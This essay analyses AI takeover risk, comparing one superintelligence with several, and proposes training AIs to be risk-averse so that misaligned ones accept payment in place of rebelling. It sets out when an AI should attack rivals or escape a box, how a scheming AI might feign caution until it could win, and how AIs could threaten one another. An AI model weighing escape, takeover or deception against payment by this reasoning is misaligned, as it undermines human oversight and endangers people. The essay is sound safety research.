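Surveys offer little direct evidence of how people would choose between a modest, safe future and a small chance of a vast one. The closest results come from straw polls that MacAskill and Assadi mention, in which people generally wouldn't accept an even chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This suggests considerable caution, but it may partly reflect a fear of dying. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. The survey didn't ask how much danger people would accept or what they would want in return.

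People differ in their attitudes to risk, so someone has to decide whose attitude counts. If d were 60% and p were 0.1, a person with r(x) = x² would prefer several AIs, while Pettigrew's moderately cautious person would prefer one. The developers of the first superintelligence might be more willing to take risks than either, and they would be choosing for everyone.

Pettigrew compares this kind of decision to one facing the leader of eight climbers on a single rope. The leader can attempt a dangerous section, where a fall would badly injure them all, or turn back. All eight agree on the odds and on how much they want to reach the summit, but three are too cautious to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back even though five would continue, because cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could seriously harm them.

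Buchak proposes a stricter rule, that a person who chooses for someone else should use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know that the other person's attitude is different. Pettigrew objects that this would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person would refuse it. The rule would also be too strict for groups, because a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous.

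Under either rule, developers couldn't justify gambling on one AI just because they were risk-neutral themselves. The rules are harder to apply to future generations, since the people who will exist depend on which future comes about. Giving cautious people more weight doesn't always favour several AIs. If d were 95% and p were 0.1, one AI would be the safer choice and also have the higher average.

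### Outcomes worse than extinction

The worst outcome considered so far is that humanity gets nothing. Some futures could be worse, such as one where enormous numbers of people or conscious machines live in constant pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that failed bargaining between AIs could lead to outcomes worse than extinction, and considers a single, jointly built system preferable from an altruistic point of view. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also list extreme suffering as a possible danger of having several AIs.

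Threats are one way that conflict could cause suffering. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. Similarly, a misaligned AI could threaten to create beings that suffer unless an aligned AI gave in to its demands. An AI that ruled alone would have nobody to threaten, and if no AI cared about suffering, threatening to cause it would achieve nothing. The danger is therefore greatest when aligned and misaligned AIs exist side by side, which is the future that having several AIs is supposed to make possible.

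The calculation can include this danger by counting a universe full of suffering as −1, as bad as a universe under aligned control would be good. Suppose several AIs have a probability s of producing it and otherwise give humanity its sure 10%, while one AI has a 10% chance of giving humanity everything and otherwise leaves nothing. For a person with r(x) = x², several AIs are worth −1 + 1.1(1 − s)², compared with 0.01 for one AI. This person should switch to one AI once s is above about 4%, whereas the limit was 68% when a war would only destroy everything. Someone with square-root utility for good outcomes would switch at about 16%. The more cautious people are about the worst case, the smaller the risk of suffering they should accept for a sure share.

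In one of Pettigrew's examples, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery. With k at 1.5, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely. A person with this attitude to risk who cared only about total happiness would rather bring humanity to a painless end than try to prolong its future. Pettigrew expects many readers to see this conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, but doesn't take a side.

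A single misaligned AI could also cause vast suffering, by creating conscious workers and treating them badly or by obeying a cruel owner whom nobody could remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a permanent dictator could make the future anything from the best possible to the worst possible. If one AI and several AIs each had a 1% chance of filling the universe with suffering, the person with r(x) = x² would again prefer several, and would do so until the chance with several rose above about 5%. The risk of terrible outcomes therefore favours one AI only if rivalry makes them considerably more likely.

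Having more AIs could make some suffering more likely but the very worst case less likely. If each AI independently had a 1% chance of wanting to create suffering, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten AIs did, but it would probably control only a tenth of all resources. The average amount of suffering would be the same as with one AI. It would be lower if the other nine could stop the cruel AI, and higher if the cruel AI could threaten the rest or do harm far beyond its own territory. Forethought adds a similar danger to its model of human powerholders, in which a single rare "destroyer" can ruin the future for everyone. Adding powerholders beyond some number then makes the future worse.

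Suffering may outweigh every other consideration for some people. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a hellish future ten times as large would be ten times as bad, even if a wonderful future ten times as large would be only slightly better. Someone who agreed would care little whether humanity got a tenth of the universe or all of it. They should choose whichever future was likely to contain less suffering, even if it made extinction more likely.

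Such a person would find several AIs much more attractive if the AIs could agree to ban threats. *Convergence and Compromise* recommends trying hard to prevent threats even if this requires sacrifices, but doubts that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. An AI that gained a lot from making threats would want something in return for giving them up.

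## How the AIs' own attitudes to risk change the outcome

In a world of several AIs, each would have to choose between keeping its share of resources and gambling on trying to take everything. Its preference would depend partly on its attitude to risk, which some researchers hope to shape through training.

### Keeping a share or gambling on everything

Suppose an AI has a secure share s of all resources. It could instead attack its rivals, with a probability w of winning everything and otherwise losing all it has. A risk-neutral AI values the attack at w and its share at s, so it attacks if w is above s. A risk-averse AI with square-root utility also values the attack at w, because winning everything is worth √1 = 1, but it values its share at √s, so it attacks only if w is above √s. If s is 0.1, the risk-neutral AI attacks when its chance of winning is above 10%, and the risk-averse AI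 only when it is above about 32%.

More generally, an AI that values a share x at xᵃ attacks if w is above sᵃ. The table gives the chance of winning that each AI needs before it attacks.

| How the AI values a share x | Holding 1% | Holding 10% | Holding 50% | Holding 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² (it likes risk) | 0.01% | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| x (risk-neutral) | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| √x | 10% | 32% | 71% | 95% |
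| x to the power ¼ | 32% | 56% | 84% | 97% |

The difference between risk-neutral and cautious AIs matters most when an AI's share is small. An AI that already holds 90% has little more to gain, so it needs good odds whether it is risk-neutral or cautious.

Caution also widens the range of deals the AIs would accept. In the earlier example, two risk-neutral AIs put their own chances of winning at 40% and 90%, and no division could satisfy both. With square-root utility, they would accept shares as small as 13% and 65%, so they could make a deal even though at least one of them was badly wrong about its strength.

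### When a share might not last

A share is secure only if rivals leave it alone. Let h be the probability that the share lasts, and suppose that a war would destroy a fraction c of all resources. The AI then attacks if

w > h × (s/(1 − c))ᵃ.

If a war would destroy nothing, a risk-neutral AI with a secure 10% share would attack when its chance of winning was above 10%, while one with square-root utility would need a chance above 32%. If the AI had only an even chance of keeping its share, these thresholds would fall to 5% and 16%. Fear of losing its share makes either AI more willing to attack, but the risk-averse one still needs better odds.

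This reverses when the AI's share is larger than everything a war would leave. Suppose the leading AI holds 80% of all resources and has an even chance of keeping them if it waits. If it attacks, it has an 80% chance of winning, but the war would destroy 60% of all resources and leave the winner with 40%. Waiting gives it 40% on average and attacking gives it 32%, so a risk-neutral leader waits. For a leader with square-root utility, waiting is worth 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45, and attacking is worth 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.51, so it attacks. Like someone buying insurance, it accepts a lower average for a better chance of ending up with something.

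Risk aversion can therefore be dangerous in a leader that expects an attack. In this example, the leader would wait if it thought its share was more than about 57% likely to last, which depends partly on its rival's attitude to risk. If the rival's 20% share were secure, a risk-neutral rival would attack if its chance of winning were above 50%, while one with square-root utility would attack only if it were above 71%. Two cautious AIs might keep the peace if each knew that the other was cautious, but might not if each had to guess.

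### Paying AIs to cooperate

The idea of using risk aversion as a safety measure dates back to at least 2010, when Shulman suggested in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that if robustly safe AIs proved infeasible, developers could still build AIs whose demand for resources was easy to satisfy. Shulman's 2011 conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, gives one reason to want such a fallback, which is that early AIs may not yet have learned the concepts designers need to specify what they want.

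In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described an AI confined to a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward. The AI would prefer the universe, but it thinks it is more likely to get the reward. If the reward were certain, the AI would cooperate as long as it valued the reward more than 80% as much as the universe.

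Salamon argued that many AIs might be risk-averse about resources without any special training. Consider an AI that wants copies of a certain genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If it needs the whole universe to reach the maximum, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far beyond what the universe could hold, the AI might look for unknown physics that would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want resources mainly for experiments, and twice the resources wouldn't make a discovery twice as likely.

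In the talk, Salamon also identified the plan's main limits: people might break their promises or lose the power to keep them, and a very powerful AI might be more certain of escaping than of being rewarded. Salamon thought the approach was worth investigating but not something to count on, and listed applying it to more than one AI as a possible extension.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill developed the idea much further in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose that companies train AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

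u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth, not its chance of winning, and α measures how risk-averse the AI is. As wealth grows, utility rises from 0 toward 1 but never reaches it. In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, so $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has a utility of 0.993, and the whole universe has a utility only slightly higher than that.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. People promise it $394 if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Rebelling has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is very slightly more, so the AI cooperates. If it discounts future income by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth as much to it as $394 now. A risk-neutral AI in the same position would want almost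 the whole universe in return for cooperating, because it would have only a 51% chance of getting what people promised.

If P is the chance of a successful takeover and Q is the chance of payment, the AI cooperates for any payment above

−ln(1 − P/Q)/α.

If the AI in the example were 90% sure of payment, about $81 would be enough. As P approaches Q, the required payment rises without limit, and no payment is enough unless the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to take over successfully.

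Developers don't need to hit an exact value of α. An AI with an α of 0.000001 is close to risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, but in the same situation it would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. An extremely risk-averse AI, however, might choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because a CARA AI doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. For example, an AI with square-root utility and a million dollars would prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $40. A CARA AI with α = 0.01 values that gamble at about $38 however much money it has, so it always takes the $40.

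This also matters for an AI that runs as many copies. If a thousand copies each took the gamble and pooled their winnings, they would almost certainly get close to $50 each, which could persuade many kinds of risk-averse AI to gamble together. CARA copies would still refuse, because they would value the pooled gamble at about $38,000 in total, less than the $40,000 they could get for certain.

### What carries over to rival AIs

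Thornley and MacAskill discuss deals between people and AIs, but much of their reasoning also applies to deals between two AIs. When the stakes are whole galaxies, even a tiny share gives a CARA AI nearly all the utility it could have. It will therefore choose peace if it is more likely to keep that share than to win by attacking. An aligned AI could satisfy a misaligned CARA rival this way while keeping almost everything for people.

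The condition may even be easier to meet between rivals. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be almost certain of defeating people, who then couldn't buy it off. They hope that earlier, weaker AIs would already have helped to align it. A superintelligence with a strong rival would be less sure of winning, so risk aversion might do more good with several AIs than if people faced a single AI alone. But if the leading AI had a 92% chance of winning, as in the lag-attack-defence example, its rival's promises would have to be more than 92% reliable.

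Trust could be harder to establish between rivals, because a misaligned AI has no record of keeping promises and might gain the whole universe by breaking one. AI companies could build such a record by paying small wages over many years, and the wages would be too small to tempt them to cheat.

Rivals also weaken one of Thornley and MacAskill's replies to the worry that a CARA AI, which cares enormously about avoiding losses, might try to take over to prevent a disaster. In their example, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and it faces a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, so it cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of receiving a payment that it can use to make 394 blue paperclips. The chance of a disaster without the payment to soften it is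 then only 9.8%, so the AI cooperates.

This works because the AI keeps its payment even if the disaster happens. If the disaster were an attack by a rival that destroyed everything the AI owned, the payment would not soften the loss. The AI would then be comparing a 20% risk with a 10% risk, and it would rebel. So a CARA AI that feared total defeat by a rival could have a strong reason to attack first.

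### Training on small prizes

All of this assumes that developers can make AIs risk-averse and that they will stay risk-averse when the stakes are enormous. Developers can't train an AI on real chances to rule the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its risk aversion carries over to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. "Cooperate" gave a high chance of a moderate prize, and "Rebel" gave a lower chance of a far larger one. The table shows how often the model cooperated when the stakes were astronomical.

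| Method | How it works | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The original model | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked, risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions two or three options are exactly tied for best | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to favour risk-averse answers over risk-neutral ones | 52% |
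| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. They found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from two other families.

Even after the best training, Qwen3-8B rebelled about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The problem is worse with several AIs, because if each of ten AIs independently had a 70% chance of cooperating, all ten would cooperate only about 3% of the time.

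A model might also learn to answer this kind of question without becoming more risk-averse in general. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training models on a description of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model that could see the description scored the student model's answers to open-ended questions about money, computing budgets and other risky decisions. The student learned to answer as if it could see the description too, and it never saw the test's multiple-choice format during training.

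On that test, two Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as the copies that could see the description, while two Qwen models improved much less. The results changed when Dhoot and colleagues varied the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or asking the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained Qwen models then chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained by the earlier methods. With Gemma, the earlier methods did as well or better. When given no menu of options, models trained by the earlier methods often staked their whole budget on the gamble. The larger character-trained Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question testing the exact degree of risk aversion.

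As a side effect, character training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. That could undermine the purpose of the training, because in Thompson's model the impatient AI takes everything at once. An AI that cares less about the future also has less reason to protect a wage or a share that it would receive over many years.

None of these experiments used real prizes or real chances to take power. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could pretend to be cautious until it had a good opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this risk but think training could make an AI risk-averse before it could scheme, because risk aversion is simpler to learn than obeying complicated instructions. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

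### Early warnings

Some critics would rather have misaligned AIs that take risks. A risk-neutral AI with nothing to lose might attempt a takeover with only a 1% chance of success. It would probably fail, and the attempt might alarm governments enough to slow AI development. A cautious AI might do nothing suspicious until it was almost sure of winning.

But even a 1% chance of takeover is a large risk to accept for the sake of a warning, and over ten such attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. An attempt that got far enough to convince sceptics would probably have had more than a 1% chance of success. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction at one company.

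Risk-averse AIs could provide evidence about what they want more safely. Thornley and MacAskill suggest offering an AI a modest sum to spend almost however it likes and seeing what it chooses. Anyone with access to the AI could repeat the test by telling it to give the money to a particular charity while promising not to punish it for refusing. A misaligned AI that trusted the promise would have a reason to keep the money.

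This evidence would be less dramatic than a failed coup. Companies might also retrain their AIs until the AIs stopped accepting such offers, which could make the AIs better at hiding. Still, the case for welcoming early attempts gets weaker as AIs become more powerful, because once several superintelligences exist, even a failed attack could start a war that kills people.

### Bribes and threats

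If developers can buy an AI's loyalty for a few hundred dollars, outsiders might be able to as well. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a CARA AI cares much more about how credible an offer is than about how large it is. If it thinks its developers have a 51% chance of paying it $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of keeping a promise, the outsider can't win it over even by offering the universe. A risk-neutral AI would give up the $394 for that offer even if it thought the outsider would almost certainly cheat. Developers could also test the AI with fake offers, so it would never know whether an offer came from a real outsider.

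Threats may be a bigger problem. In the paperclip example, the CARA AI would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. A rival that knew this could threaten to make red paperclips unless the AI changed sides. Giving in would help only if it made the red paperclips less likely, so the rival would need a way to check whether the AI had obeyed. Developers can usually observe their own AI more closely than an outsider can, and they could reward it for reporting threats. But a rival superintelligence might be much better at observing than any human outsider, which would weaken this defence in a world with several superintelligences.

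### Conceding too much

Risk aversion is most useful in misaligned AIs, but developers don't know in advance which AIs those will be, so they would have to train all of them to be risk-averse. An aligned AI might then get less when it bargains with bolder rivals, since Nash's bargaining solution implies that the more risk-averse party does worse.

With CARA, the loss could be extreme. If two CARA AIs bargain over a vast quantity of resources, Nash's solution divides it almost exactly in inverse proportion to their values of α. Their chances of winning a war hardly matter, because both are close to their maximum utility under any reasonable division. Two AIs with the same α get half each. If the aligned AI has an α of 0.01 and the misaligned one has an α of 0.000001, the aligned AI gets only about 0.01% of the total. If the misaligned AI is more cautious by the same margin, the shares reverse.

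An aligned AI therefore loses resources only if it is more cautious than its rival. In the earlier example with two equally strong AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the expected aligned share fell to 7.7% because only aligned AIs were cautious. If both AIs had square-root utility whether or not they were aligned, they would split resources evenly and the expected share would return to 10%.

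Another answer is to separate how an AI treats risks to its own pay from how it treats risks to the resources it manages. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to a hedge fund that designs bonuses so that cautious traders take risks with the fund's money. For example, people could pay an AI with α = 0.01 about $10 for securing a tenth of all resources, $67 for half and $391 for all of them. The AI would then be indifferent between a guaranteed tenth and a 10% chance of all the resources, so it would bargain as if it were risk-neutral.

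Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) works best if the AI cares mainly about its pay. If the AI cared directly about human welfare, CARA could make it put too much weight on avoiding terrible outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such an AI might drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something worse. They advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and to aim for AIs that follow instructions within firm limits.

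Some current models already choose more cautiously for people than for themselves. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself, 9.5 when playing for another AI and 8.0 when playing for a person. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were also clearly more cautious for people, while four of the nine made no meaningful distinction. If this tendency lasts, an AI bargaining for humanity might concede more than one bargaining for itself.

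### Competition for boldness

Developers may have a reason to make their own AIs bolder even if everyone would be safer with cautious ones. In the earlier example of two equally strong AIs, a risk-neutral AI gets 63% of resources when bargaining with a rival that has square-root utility, compared with 50% if both have the same attitude to risk. A developer that expects its competitors to train cautious AIs can therefore gain 13 percentage points by training a risk-neutral one. If all developers do this, the AIs split resources evenly again but lose the wider range of acceptable deals that caution would have given them.

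Competition over time could also favour bolder AIs. Suppose that in each round, an AI can bet any part of its resources with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. A risk-neutral AI stakes everything, since that gives the highest average return. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6% chance of being 1,024 times richer and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. An AI that stakes a fifth of its resources each time typically ends up about 22% richer.

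If 1,000 AIs of each kind made independent bets, about six of the bold ones would survive the ten rounds, but they would hold about four-fifths of all resources. With only ten bold AIs, there would be a 94% chance of all ten being ruined. A world with very many AIs is therefore more likely to end up controlled by a few that took extreme risks and were lucky. Such bold AIs can win only short contests, though, because after 100 rounds all 1,000 of them would almost certainly be ruined.

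A CARA AI with α at 0.01 would stake only about $20 in each round, no matter how rich it was. Thornley and MacAskill see this reluctance to invest as a safety feature because it stops misaligned AIs from gradually buying up the world. The same reluctance would seriously handicap an aligned AI with less risk-averse rivals, unless its pay encouraged it to take risks with the resources it managed for people.

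The evidence on whether AIs are becoming bolder is mixed. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 valued the 20-token gamble at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which counts as neutral because the test used only whole numbers of tokens. The researchers suspect that newer models are more likely to calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. If so, the trend may be due more to better arithmetic than to competition.

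The leading models were more cautious when the stakes were higher. For gambles with equal chances of $5 million and $15 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about 8% less than the $10 million average to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 15% less, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24% less. For comparison, an AI with square-root utility and no other wealth would accept about 7% less. A CARA AI with α at 0.01 would accept almost 50% less, because it would hardly value anything beyond the guaranteed $5 million.

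These models are therefore far from the attitude that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, although several are at least as cautious as the square-root AIs in the examples above. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, stayed close to risk-neutral at every level from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious than Opus 5 and often refused to choose, so greater ability doesn't always make AIs bolder. But all these choices were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that they may not predict what an AI would do when it could act for itself.
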